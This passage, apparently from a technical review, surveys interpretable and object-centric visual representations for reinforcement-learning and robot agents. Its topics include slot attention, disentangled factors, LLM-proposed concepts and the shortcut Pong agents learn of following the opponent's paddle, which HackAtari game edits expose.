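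On five simulated tasks, the policies succeeded at least 70% of the time even with masks that were only 25% accurate. Giving the same masks directly to the agent as an extra image channel led to success rates as low as 30%. The researchers made these masks by flipping pixels at random, but real segmentation errors are more systematic, such as outlining the wrong object. They therefore measured the overlap between Grounded-SAM2's masks and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.910 for lifting a block, 0.228 for the microwave and 0.007 for turning a knob.

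CDE still learned the knob task better than the alternatives. This robustness is impressive, but it makes the feature harder to interpret. If the masks almost never covered the knob, the policy is unlikely to have learned a representation of the knob from them. Like the coordinates in CGGT, the predicted mask is also a side output and not a bottleneck.

Once trained, the policy runs without Grounded-SAM2. Mao and colleagues transferred a policy from simulation to a real robot arm without further training, and it lifted the block in 8 of 10 attempts. Unlike iTRACE's tests, this one involved zero-shot generalisation to a different setting, but the sample is small and they report no results for other methods on the real arm.

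### Learning what "left of" means

Even a correctly named relation can have the wrong definition for a particular game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder. In Skiing, the player has to react to a flag before reaching it, so "left of the flag" should mean to the left and slightly uphill. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent adjust such definitions through play.

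Their agents use logical rules, such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder on the same level". A small network $v$ represents each spatial relation. It receives only the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects and outputs how true the relation is, from 0 to 1. A language model supplies a rough first definition, $g$, as a few lines of code. Training then combines the usual reinforcement learning loss with a penalty for differing from that definition:

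$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + c\left(1 - \eta\,\frac{t}{T}\right) L_{\text{align}}.$$

$L_{\text{align}}$ measures the mismatch between $v$ and $g$ over a 49-by-49 grid of offsets. The constant $c$ sets its weight, $t$ is the current training step out of $T$, and $\eta$ controls how quickly the penalty fades. Without the penalty, the agent could swap "left" and "right".

Shindo and colleagues first trained agents in simplified games with no enemies:

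| Source of the spatial relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 3,683 | 983 | – |
| GPT-4o's code, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 | −5,171 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet's code, unchanged | 910 | 559 | −5,388 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 | −5,086 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o | 3,540 | 874 | −5,253 |
| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet | 3,625 | 981 | −5,021 |
| None (ordinary frames) | 1,045 | 453 | −5,492 |

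Combining the models' definitions with the reward clearly mattered in Kangaroo, where neither was enough alone. In the other two games, relations learned from reward alone did almost as well as the best version of GRAIL.

The researchers then fixed the relations and trained new agents in the full games. These agents combined the rules with a neural network that plays from the image. In Kangaroo, agents with expert-written relations reached the joey 3.48 times per episode, while GRAIL's agents reached it at most 0.79 times. However, GRAIL with Claude scored the most points. In Seaquest, only GRAIL's agents completed the main goal of rescuing six divers, about once per episode. They scored 334 and 868 points, compared with 4,706 for the agents with expert-written relations.

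During training in Kangaroo, performance improved as the learned relations moved away from the language model's definitions. Some of this drift was useful adaptation, but some relations stopped matching their names. One version of "on ladder" favoured the top floor even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Someone who read only the rule would misunderstand the agent. But each relation depends on just two numbers, so a person can plot all its values on a map of the screen and spot the error.

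GRAIL automates less than iTRACE. It gets its objects from OCAtari, and its rules and list of relations are fixed before training, although a language model writes the rules.

### Newer models and real robots

*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies more recent models to a robot arm. GPT-5.4 proposes concepts such as "bread inside microwave", and GPT-5.1 marks each as true or false in the training images. A small network learns to predict these labels as values between 0 and 1, and a decision tree uses these predictions to select skills such as "open microwave". Controllers trained beforehand carry out the skills. The tree learns from expert demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

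The measure of success is the share of an episode the agent completes before it first chooses a wrong skill. In these results, every method also had information from the previous step.

| Task | Vision-language model chooses directly | Linear model on the concepts | ConceptTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing fruit and snacks | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Heating bread | 68% | 80% | 85% |
| Pouring cola | 20% | 87% | 95% |
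| Brewing coffee | 5% | 18% | 37% |

The vision-language model was given only a task description, while the other two had learned from expert choices, so the first column is not a fair test of whether concepts help. Comparing the tree with the linear model is fairer because both used the same concepts.

One error was easy to trace using the tree. With the bread already in the microwave, the robot chose to open the door again instead of closing it. The value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just below the tree's threshold of 0.578. Setting the value to 1 by hand produced the correct choice without retraining.

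A threshold of 0.578 on a true-or-false concept also allows leakage. Wen and colleagues train the concept values partly to predict the expert's next skill. In the coffee task, giving this objective more weight raised completion from 44% to 80%, using the best tree depth for each setting. They warn that it can distort the concepts, so leakage may account for some of the improvement.

People still review the proposed concepts and remove any that are ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible to see. The tests do not introduce new scenes or objects, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed lists of concepts and skills may limit the method in more open-ended tasks.

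Another approach is to have the model write the whole policy. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) trains a vision-language model on artificial examples to produce behaviour trees, which are readable plans made of checks and actions. These plans worked on different real robot arms. This is a better test of transfer than training a new policy for each environment. However, it is the model's ability to write a suitable plan that transfers, and the model is a large network that nobody can read.

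## Do learned object slots, separated factors and scene maps transfer to new places?

When people or language models name features in advance, they can leave out anything nobody thought to list. A network can instead learn to divide up the scene, and people can work out afterwards what the parts mean. The parts can be separate factors such as colour and position, image regions that roughly match objects, or points and maps that describe where things are. None of these requires access to a game's memory. Most of the recent evidence comes from robots that learned by imitation, so it can't be compared directly with the results from Atari agents.

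### Separating a scene into factors

A representation is "disentangled" if each of its numbers tracks one independent aspect of the scene, such as the colour of the walls, and stays the same when other aspects change. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the appeal with an agent that must pick up oranges and avoid apples. In training, the oranges are always in a blue room and the apples in a red one. An agent that stores "orange in a blue room" as a single feature may not know what to do with an orange in a red room. If it stores the object and the room separately, it can ignore the room. It may still rely on the room, however, because in training the room predicts the reward as well as the fruit does.

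Their agent, also called DARLA, learns in two stages before the test:

1. An encoder learns to separate factors in images collected by a simple policy, without any reward.
2. The researchers freeze the encoder, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning to act on its features.
3. The agent performs the task in a changed environment with no further training.

The encoder is a beta variational autoencoder. It turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution over feature vectors, $q(z \mid x)$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from $z$. Training maximises

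$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises information about the image, because $p(z)$ is a fixed normal distribution in which all the features are independent. A feature that doesn't depend on the image matches this distribution and adds no penalty, while one with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds about $3.8\beta$. When $\beta$ is above 1, the encoder has to represent the image compactly, and it often ends up using one feature for each factor. In the robot-arm experiments, DARLA used only 8 of its 32 features.

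A high penalty can also remove information the agent needs. In a three-dimensional game, objects disappeared from the reconstructions because they took up few pixels. Training the decoder to match another network's high-level features instead of the pixels solved this.

The test in that game was easier for the agent than the fruit example would be. The agent had to collect cans and balloons and avoid hats and cakes. It trained with balloons and cakes in both green and pink rooms, which showed that the room's colour did not matter, but with cans and hats only in green rooms. The test put the cans and hats in a pink room. This combination was new to the policy, but the encoder had already seen every object in both rooms. DARLA did significantly better than agents whose encoders had trained on the same images but mixed the factors together. Across all the tasks and learning algorithms, including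 a transfer from simulation to a real robot arm, its median improvement over ordinary agents was a factor of 2.7. Versions with better-separated features also tended to transfer better (correlation 0.6).

To check what the features meant, the researchers changed one feature at a time and decoded the result into an image, a method called latent traversal. A single feature in DARLA might change the room's colours or the type of object, whereas one feature in the version with mixed factors changed both the room and the objects.

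### Replacing unfamiliar values with familiar ones

Separated features can still take values that the policy has never encountered. In *Zero shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2024; presented at ICML 2025) address this with ALDA, an agent that splits a scene into components and relates each one to values from training. They compare this to recognising a new cartoon as a person because it has arms, legs and a head.

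ALDA describes each frame with 12 numbers and keeps a list of 12 known values for each number. If $f_j(o)$ is the encoder's $j$-th output for image $o$, and $v_{jk}$ is the $k$-th value on its list, ALDA replaces the output with

$$z_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, v_{jk}, \qquad w_{jk} = \frac{e^{-\beta\,|f_j(o) - v_{jk}|}}{\sum_l e^{-\beta\,|f_j(o) - v_{jl}|}}.$$

This $\beta$ is unrelated to DARLA's. At its usual setting of 100, nearly all the weight goes to the closest known value. Each list starts with values spaced evenly from −1 to 1. With these starting values, if an unfamiliar background pushed a colour feature to 1.7, ALDA would replace it with 1 and leave the features for the robot's posture unchanged. The policy would then act as if the background had a familiar colour.

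This correction works only if the features are well separated. Suppose the new background instead moved a feature for torso angle from 0.27 to 0.64. Both values are on the list, so ALDA would accept 0.64 even though it is wrong.

Batra and Sukhatme trained ALDA by reinforcement learning on four simulated control tasks, without altering the training images. They tested it under two changes, one with extreme colours and the other with a shaking camera and a video in the background. ALDA outperformed DARLA and two other methods under both changes. It generally did not outperform SVEA trained with photographs laid over the images, but it could outperform SVEA trained with other alterations. The shaking camera and video severely reduced every method's performance. The paper reports these results only in charts.

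Some evidence suggests that replacing unfamiliar values matters in its own right. On one task, another method that separates factors but has no lists of known values did well in the changed scenes early in training, then slowly got worse, unlike the method with lists. The two methods also differ in other ways, so something other than the lists may explain the result.

Batra and Sukhatme also present a proof that if distractions never affect a critic's estimates, no single feature can mix relevant and irrelevant information. This claim seems too strong. Let $a$ be the robot's posture and $b$ the background colour, and suppose one feature stores $a + b$ and another stores $b$. If a critic uses only the difference, $(a + b) - b = a$, the background doesn't affect its estimates, even though the first feature mixes the two. An agent can therefore be robust even if a person can't interpret its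 features individually.

The researchers judged ALDA's features by eye, because the standard measures of disentanglement require knowing the true factors. In latent traversals, one feature changed the orientation of the walking figure's torso and another the angle of its left hip. They were less smooth in the pole-balancing task, where most training images look alike. The traversals show only what the encoder stores, and nobody has interpreted the network that combines features from three frames before the agent chooses an action.

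### Separated factors on a robot arm

Batra and Sukhatme (2025) applied ALDA to robot arms in a follow-up, *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*. They combined it with Diffusion Policy, an imitation method that starts with a random movement and gradually removes the noise from it. They used 200 human demonstrations to train a real arm to pick up a red cube, then tested it 20 times in each changed setting. The table also includes ACT, another imitation method.

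| Change | ALDA with Diffusion Policy | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Overhead lights on | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| Torch shining from the left | 70% | 0% | 55% |
| Torch shining from the middle or right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Grey cube | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra objects | 60% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods were equally good in the original setting, so ALDA's advantage under most of the changes is a real gain in robustness. But in simulation, the robot almost never succeeded when the table was a new colour. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that the encoder had not separated the table's colour from the cube's, because the two had never varied independently in training. Varying the table's colour during training reduced the problem. This fits a general difficulty with learned factors. Many ways of dividing up a scene can explain the same training images, and the encoder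 may not learn the one a person would choose.

Separated factors also did not help ALDA handle rotated camera images. Its reinforcement learning version succeeded in 98% of simulated attempts with upright images but in less than 2% with rotated ones, until the researchers added a separate method for handling rotation.

### How slot attention divides an image

A slot is a learned vector that a network assigns to one object or region of a scene. Slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, is the usual way to fill the slots:

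1. An encoder divides the image into patches and describes each one with a vector. A 224-by-224 image has 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide.
2. The network starts with a fixed number of slots, often 7 or 10, which usually contain random values.
3. It scores how well each patch $x_i$ matches each slot $s_j$. The score is $M_{ij} = k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)/\sqrt{D}$, where the learned functions $k$ and $q$ turn patches and slots into vectors of length $D$.
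4. It divides each patch among the slots according to the scores:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}.$$

5. Each slot updates its values using the patches it has won, weighted by its share of each. The network then repeats steps 3 to 5 a few times.

Suppose a patch showing part of a cube has scores of 3, 1 and 0 for three slots. The slots then receive 84%, 11% and 4% of the patch. Each patch's shares add up to 1, so a slot can gain a larger share only if others lose some. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares add up to 1 across the patches instead, so several slots could all concentrate on the cube.

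Training the slots requires no object labels. A decoder is trained to rebuild the encoder's patch vectors from the slots alone, which favours slots that each describe a coherent region. A person can see which region each slot covers by viewing the shares $W_{ij}$ as a map. However, each slot is a vector, often of 256 numbers, and the individual numbers have no stated meaning.

### Slots under new lighting, textures and clutter

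Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of slots on robots in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*. They froze several pretrained encoders and trained the same kind of policy on each by imitation. The tasks were simulated tabletop tasks from MetaWorld and real robot-arm jobs such as putting cans in a bin. The following success rates are for changed scenes only, and each real-arm figure is based on 48 attempts.

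| Encoder | Policy receives | Simulation: extra objects | Simulation: new textures | Simulation: new lighting | Real arm: extra objects | Real arm: new textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49 patches | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 | 196 patches | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 196 patches | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| Slots trained on photographs | 10 slots | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
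| Slots trained on robot videos | 10 slots | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

The most informative comparison is between DINOv2 and the slots trained on photographs, because the network computes those slots from DINOv2's patches. The slots greatly improved success under new textures and lighting. With extra objects in the scene, they reduced success in simulation but improved it on the real arm. ResNet-50 did about as well as the best slot encoder in the real robot's original setting, so its low scores in the changed scenes reflect poor robustness rather than a general inability to do the tasks.

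The slot maps helped Chapin and colleagues work out why extra objects caused trouble. The slots for the background and the robot arm barely changed, but unfamiliar objects became part of the slots for the gripper or the target. The researchers call this slot merging, and it is more likely when the scene contains more objects than the network has slots.

They then trained a new policy for each of several slot counts. The success rate with extra objects was 34% with 4 slots and 60% with 20. The 20-slot policy had almost no generalisation gap, but this was partly because its success rate in the original scenes was only about 61%, compared with 76% for the 10-slot policy. Extra slots can split one object into several parts, and the policy then has to learn which parts matter.

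### Giving each slot a name

Ordinary slots may not correspond to anything relevant to the task. *STORM* (Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen, 2026) addresses this by starting each slot from the name of an object. It extracts the nouns from an instruction, adds "robot arm", and turns each name into a vector using CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. During pretraining on labelled photographs, it learns to match the region each slot covers to the slot's name.

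STORM also has to stop one slot from taking over the whole image. If $P_k$ is the fraction of the patches that slot $k$ receives out of $K$ slots, it adds the penalty

$$L_{\text{pen}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_k P_k \log P_k.$$

The penalty is 1 if a single slot receives everything and 0 if all the slots receive equal amounts.

The slots then adapt slowly to images from the robot while the policy learns by imitation. Errors in the policy's actions do not change the slots, so the policy cannot train them to carry extra information. This removes one source of leakage, but a vector labelled "cup" can still contain much more than whether a cup is present.

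The next table gives success rates in familiar and changed scenes. The changed scenes had extra objects, new textures or, in simulation, new lighting. LIBERO is a set of 90 simulated household and office tasks. DINOSAUR uses unnamed slots.

| Encoder | MetaWorld, familiar | MetaWorld, changed | LIBERO, familiar | LIBERO, changed | Real arm, familiar | Real arm, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
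| DINOv2, frozen | 73.8% | 39.6% | 78.9% | 70.3% | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 71.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% | 65.3% | 40.2% | 12.4% |
| DINOSAUR | 73.2% | 46.0% | 77.3% | 73.2% | 40.1% | 27.2% |
| STORM | 74.8% | 52.3% | 89.6% | 83.1% | 55.2% | 41.9% |

The 0.1% cannot be exact, because with only 15 attempts per task, a single success would have given a higher average. The MetaWorld results are the clearest evidence that slots improve robustness, since the encoders did almost equally well in familiar scenes. In LIBERO, STORM lost 6.5 points in the changed scenes, compared with 4.1 for DINOSAUR and 8.6 for frozen DINOv2. STORM's advantage in the changed scenes came mostly from doing the tasks better in general.

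Training the slots from scratch alongside the policy, instead of pretraining them, lowered success in the changed MetaWorld scenes to 32.5%, below the rate for frozen DINOv2 without slots.

Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen also tested the readability of STORM's slots more objectively than by visual inspection, comparing the slots' regions with objects that people had outlined in two collections of photographs. The overlap between each object and the region that matched it best averaged 40.6% in one collection and 27.8% in the other, hardly better than DINOSAUR's 39.5% and 27.7%. STORM was much better than DINOSAUR at grouping each object's pixels together in the first collection, scoring 45.8 against 24.6, but only slightly better in the second. A slot's name is therefore a rough guide to what the slot covers. The researchers took these measurements before the slots adapted to the robot, so they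 do not show how accurate the regions were while the robot worked.

### Slots when objects are in new positions

In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on 1,000 demonstrations of picking up a red cube and moving it to a target. They then tested it with the cube and target in new positions, keeping the scene's appearance the same. Two cameras supplied the images. The policies differed only in their visual input, and the simulator also gave each one the target's position in the images.

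| Visual input | Vectors from both cameras | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One global feature per image | 2 | 32.6% |
| Coarse 4-by-4 grid | 32 | 31.7% |
| Object slots | 14 | 55.0% |
| Full 14-by-14 grid | 392 | 1.0% |

The coarse grid had 16 times as many vectors as the global feature but was no more successful, which supports Li and colleagues' view that how a network organises information can matter more than the amount. The full grid's result is weak evidence for this view because, as they acknowledge, that grid needed so much memory that they had to remove the policy's access to earlier frames and make it predict one action at a time instead of ten. The study therefore has no fair comparison between slots and a detailed grid. Each of the other success rates comes from repeated tests of one trained policy, which does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

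The slots alone did not solve the problem of location, and the slot policy's success rate fell to 31.0% without the target's position from the simulator. With the target's position, more accurate camera measurements and sharper images, it rose to 68.7%. Giving the policy the target's position in the images reduced near misses, in which the arm got close to the target but did not place the cube correctly, from 31% to 21%. Giving it the exact three-dimensional coordinates instead reduced them to 2.5%. Failures to grasp the cube did not become less common.

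Grasping was a much bigger problem when the robot had to stack one cube on another. The robot stacked the cube in 5.3% of attempts and never grasped it in 72%. Li and colleagues attribute the failed grasps to the arm hiding the cube from one of the cameras, because the slot encoder had no memory of where the cube had been.

The researchers' slot maps for clean episodes show small slots covering the cube, the target and the arm, and one large slot covering 122 of the 196 patches, mostly the table. Competition between slots makes it less likely that one will take in the whole image. The researchers argue that it prevents this, but if it did, STORM's extra penalty would be unnecessary.

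### Feature points and mid-level maps

The simplest thing to extract from a region is its location. In 2015, Finn and colleagues introduced feature points in *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*. Each channel of a convolutional network responds more strongly to some parts of an image than others. Their method turns the responses $a_c(p)$ at positions $p$ into weights that add up to 1, then takes the average position:

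$$f_c = \sum_p p \cdot \frac{e^{a_c(p)/\alpha}}{\sum_{p'} e^{a_c(p')/\alpha}}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly the average favours the largest responses. The network learns which points are useful by reconstructing the image from them, and a robot then uses reinforcement learning to learn how to act on their coordinates. Finn and colleagues used this method to teach a real robot skills such as pushing a toy block and hanging a loop of rope on a hook.

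A person can draw a feature point on the image and watch what it follows, but the point can be misleading because it marks the average position of a channel's response. If a channel responds equally to two identical cups at horizontal positions 20 and 80, the point will be at 50, where there may be nothing.

STORM uses almost the same calculation in a 2026 robot system. It finds the centre of each slot's region and gives the coordinates to the policy along with the slot. In MetaWorld, this raised success from 64.4% to 74.8% in familiar scenes and from 45.5% to 52.3% in changed ones. Giving the policy the corners of a box around each region helped much less, raising success only to 68.8% and 46.2%. Giving it the whole region resulted in 69.4% and 52.8%, so the centre point was about as useful as the whole region in changed scenes. Anyone can check a point against the image, but the policy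 still receives the slot vectors and may depend on information in them that nobody can read.

Mid-level vision describes the whole scene using properties such as depth, the direction each surface faces and the boundaries between objects. *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (Sax et al., 2018) tested it for navigation. The researchers fed features from networks already trained to estimate such properties into reinforcement learning agents. These agents trained in some buildings and were tested in entirely different ones. They generalised where agents trained from scratch on pixels failed, but only if the researchers chose suitable features for the task.

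*Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to robot arms. Mid-level features worked better under large changes than domain randomisation, which varies the appearance of the training scenes. Mid-level features also transferred from simulation to real robots in navigation tasks. DeGuV's depth masks rely on the similar idea that geometry changes less than colour.

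Depth maps and object boundaries are easy to read, and researchers routinely check them against sensor measurements or human labels. However, the agents in these two studies acted on the networks' internal features, not on the finished maps. The networks can decode those features into maps, but the maps do not show how the policy uses the features.

### Matching patches to an instruction

A drone in a new place may also have to find an object that was never in its training. Chahine, Quach and colleagues (2024), in *Flex*, approach this with a pretrained vision-language model, which they freeze and use only to produce features. Such a model normally summarises a whole image in one vector, which loses the locations a drone needs. Flex computes a separate vector for each part of the image:

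1. It divides the camera image into a grid of up to 16 by 16 patches.
2. For each patch $j$, it changes the scores $G$ that determine how much attention the image encoder pays to every patch: $\hat{G} = G + \alpha(\mathbf{1} - M^{(j)})$. The mask $M^{(j)}$ is 1 for patches to keep and 0 for the rest. Because $\alpha$ is a very large negative number, the rest receive almost no attention.
3. The remaining layers of the encoder process the result, and the model combines it with the instruction, such as "Fly to the red ball".
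4. A small policy network receives the vectors from all the patches and sets the drone's speed in three directions and its rate of turn.

The same patch therefore has different features under different instructions. Only the policy network needs training, and it learned by imitation from 300 simulated demonstration flights to a red or blue ball.

Chahine and colleagues tested the drone in the training scene and in a simulated stadium with different ground, walls and colours. The targets included new shapes and objects such as a jeep, a horse and a watermelon. Flex needed a grid of at least 8 by 8 patches to succeed close to 90% of the time in every test. With the finest grid and the best policy network, success fell below 90% only in the stadium, when the drone confused purple targets with purple walls.

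The researchers then flew a real drone over a campus lawn without training the policy further. It reached targets such as a star and a cardboard man in a wig. They report "no notable failures" but don't give the number of flights. This is impressive for a policy trained on two coloured balls, but one stadium and one lawn are a small sample. The target was also in view at the start of every flight, so the drone never had to search for it.

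Flex's features are less readable than slots or points. Each vector belongs to a known patch and instruction, but its individual numbers have no stated meaning. Chahine and colleagues, who developed Flex, studied the policy's decisions through post-hoc interpretation, grouping similar features.

Matching features to the instruction also did not guarantee that the policy would follow it. A drone trained on demonstrations with only a red ball later flew to the red ball whenever there was one, regardless of the instruction. Adding demonstrations with a blue ball largely solved this, because the drone could no longer imitate every flight correctly while ignoring the instruction.

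## Do object-based agents hold up when the game itself changes?

The drone that flew to the red ball regardless of its instructions had learned a rule that worked on every training flight. Pong agents learn similar rules, which are easier to study because only three objects move and researchers can alter each one separately. An agent that works from an accurate list of objects should not be affected by a repainted paddle, but it may still have learned to react to the wrong object, and Pong can test for that too.

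### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

The computer-controlled opponent in Pong follows the ball up and down, keeping its paddle almost level with the ball. An agent can therefore return the ball by staying level with either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

The two strategies put the agent in different places when the opponent stops following the ball. Suppose the opponent hits the ball from row 80 of the screen, and the ball will reach the agent's side at row 140. Normally the opponent follows the ball to about row 140, so an agent that copies the opponent's height ends up in the right place. If the opponent stays at row 80 after its shot, the agent goes to row 80 and misses.

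Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut by reading the decision tree of a SCoBots agent, which chooses actions from named objects and relations. The tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This led the researchers to look closely at the opponent and realise that it tracks the ball. They suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle's position more reliable.

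To confirm this, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Pixel-based agents and SCoBots trained without human guidance both fell to random play. The researchers then removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retrained them. The retrained agents could play with the opponent visible or invisible, by returning steep shots that it struggled to reach.

An agent that receives no information about the opponent has the same inputs whether or not the opponent is visible, so its success with an invisible opponent is not a separate achievement. The agents' ability to play the original game without this information is more informative, because it shows that they never needed the opponent's position.

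### Why saliency maps did not reveal the shortcut

A saliency map shows which pixels influence an agent, but not how the agent uses them. The maps for the pixel agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked reassuring. But an agent that follows the opponent's paddle could produce the same map as one that follows the ball and checks the opponent's position to aim its shots.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had already made a more general criticism in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the game, which they did for three types of saliency map in Atari games. They concluded that the maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than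 for explaining it.

If a Pong agent follows the ball, hiding the opponent should make little difference to how often it returns the ball. The pixel agents' performance collapsed when the opponent was hidden, so the test disproved that explanation, which the map alone could not have done.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how agents trained with four algorithms distribute their attention among the objects in a game. It also tests how much reward the agents lose in Breakout when either the bricks or the score display and upper wall are recoloured, with a similar number of pixels changed in each case. It repeats this test after every million training steps to compare attention with robustness as both develop.

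A decision tree has an advantage over a map here because the tree is the policy itself, while a map only estimates what influences the policy. The researchers could establish from the tree alone that the SCoBots agent used the opponent's paddle. The tree only suggested that the pixel agents did the same, and the researchers needed the altered game to support that.

### The most readable input did worst

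Readable inputs helped people find the shortcut but did not stop agents from learning it. Blüml and colleagues tested this with OCCAM, their method for masking Atari frames. They trained PPO agents on six kinds of input in ordinary Pong, then tested them against a "lazy" opponent that stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. In some tests, the game also randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. Scores range from −21 to 21.

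| Input | Original | Lazy opponent | Lazy opponent, random repeats | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frames | 21 | −4 | −7 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 12 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 12 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 3 | 21 |
| Object channels | 21 | 12 | 17 | 21 |
| List of objects | 21 | −21 | −19 | −21 |

Every agent had a perfect score in the original game. Against the lazy opponent, the agents that received a list of named objects lost every point, while all the agents with masked images won on average. The ranking of the masks is uncertain because object masks did best without random repeats, object channels did best with them, and the confidence interval for binary masks without repeats runs from −2 to 20. But the list did worst by a wide margin in both conditions.

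Blüml and colleagues explain this through locality. A convolutional network processes an image in small patches, so it can easily relate objects that are close together. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when the agent has to hit it, whereas the opponent's paddle is on the far side of the screen. When the input is a list of coordinates, the opponent's height and the ball's height are each a single number, and a network can use either just as easily, however far apart the objects are. Blüml and colleagues also draw on a theory of shortcut learning, which holds that networks tend to use the features that are easiest to extract, even when others predict the right answer better.

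This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Locality cannot be enough on its own, because the agents with ordinary frames also used a convolutional network and still scored −4. Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of locality and masking. The list also covered fewer frames and went through a different type of network, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the list.

Ordinary frames also do not always lead to the shortcut. With ordinary frames, C51, an algorithm that predicts a range of possible rewards instead of a single average, scored 18 against the lazy opponent, but this fell to 1 with random repeats. The training algorithm can therefore matter as much as the input.

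Blüml and colleagues say that their results contradict the claim that agents need symbolic extraction (a list of objects with named properties) to overcome the shortcut in Pong. They are right that masks largely prevented the shortcut without anyone naming relations or removing the opponent. But the main argument for SCoBots was that people can find and correct a shortcut if they can read an agent's concepts, and the table does not count against that. Blüml and colleagues knew to test a lazy opponent because people had already found the shortcut by reading a tree.

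The table suggests that an agent given objects in a clean, readable form will not necessarily use the right ones. Describing objects by their position relative to the agent's paddle would not obviously help either. If the ball and the opponent are at nearly the same height, their heights relative to the agent are also nearly the same, and the unguided SCoBots used a relative position of this kind for their shortcut.

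### Changing a game through its memory

The lazy opponent comes from HackAtari, which now includes more than 200 variations of over 30 Atari games. The source code of these games is not public, which is why HackAtari edits their memory instead. It creates the lazy opponent as follows:

1. It reads the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed.
2. If the speed is positive, the ball is moving towards the agent.
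3. In that case, it overwrites the opponent's vertical position with the previous value, so the opponent stays where it is.

Edits to the games can stop the cars in Freeway, remove the monkeys and falling coconuts from Kangaroo, or move the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels. These edits hardly slow the games down, so testing or training an agent on a variation takes about as long as on the original.

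*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses HackAtari to test agents mainly on simplified games, meaning changed games in which people do at least as well as in the original. An agent may do badly in a harder game simply because the game is harder, but that does not explain poor performance in a simplified one.

They conclude that agents which fail in simplified games have learned shortcuts. The evidence for this is strong in Pong, where a decision tree independently revealed the shortcut. It is weaker in Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating blocks of ice and one variation keeps the blocks still. An agent that fails there might have learned a shortcut, such as timing its jumps by some misleading cue. But it might also have learned a sensible way to jump between moving blocks that doesn't work when they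 stop, which would be a failure to generalise but not a shortcut.

### Testing people on the same changes

To check that the variations were simplifications, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played a variation for 15 minutes.

The paper reports 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. The figure of 128 is better supported. According to an appendix, 160 people took part and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who did not finish, stopped playing actively or had technical problems. The paper does not explain the figure of 134. With 128 participants, there were eight or nine per game.

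People's average scores rose in 13 of the 15 variations. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where two police cars chase the player from the start, and by about a third in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. In Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, people improved from 460 points to 2,431. All six kinds of pixel agent averaged 81 points or fewer in that version, after scoring between 6,244 and 14,269 in the original.

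The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and no group played the original again to show how much they would have improved anyway. They also read instructions, and the example page for Freeway explains the goal and mentions that all the cars are stopped. The agents had to infer the goal from points alone, and Kangaroo gives points for punching monkeys.

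Some of the improvements are also uncertain because so few people played each game. The confidence intervals for the original and changed versions overlap in nine of the 15 games. Since the same people played both versions, this overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, but it makes its size hard to judge.

The people also started from a low level of skill. In Pong they averaged −15 in the original game and −12 against the lazy opponent. The PPO agents fell from 18 to −15, about where the people had started. The study therefore shows that people adapt better than the agents, but it doesn't show that they play better. But the people had less than an hour of experience, while most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play.

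### How the agents compared

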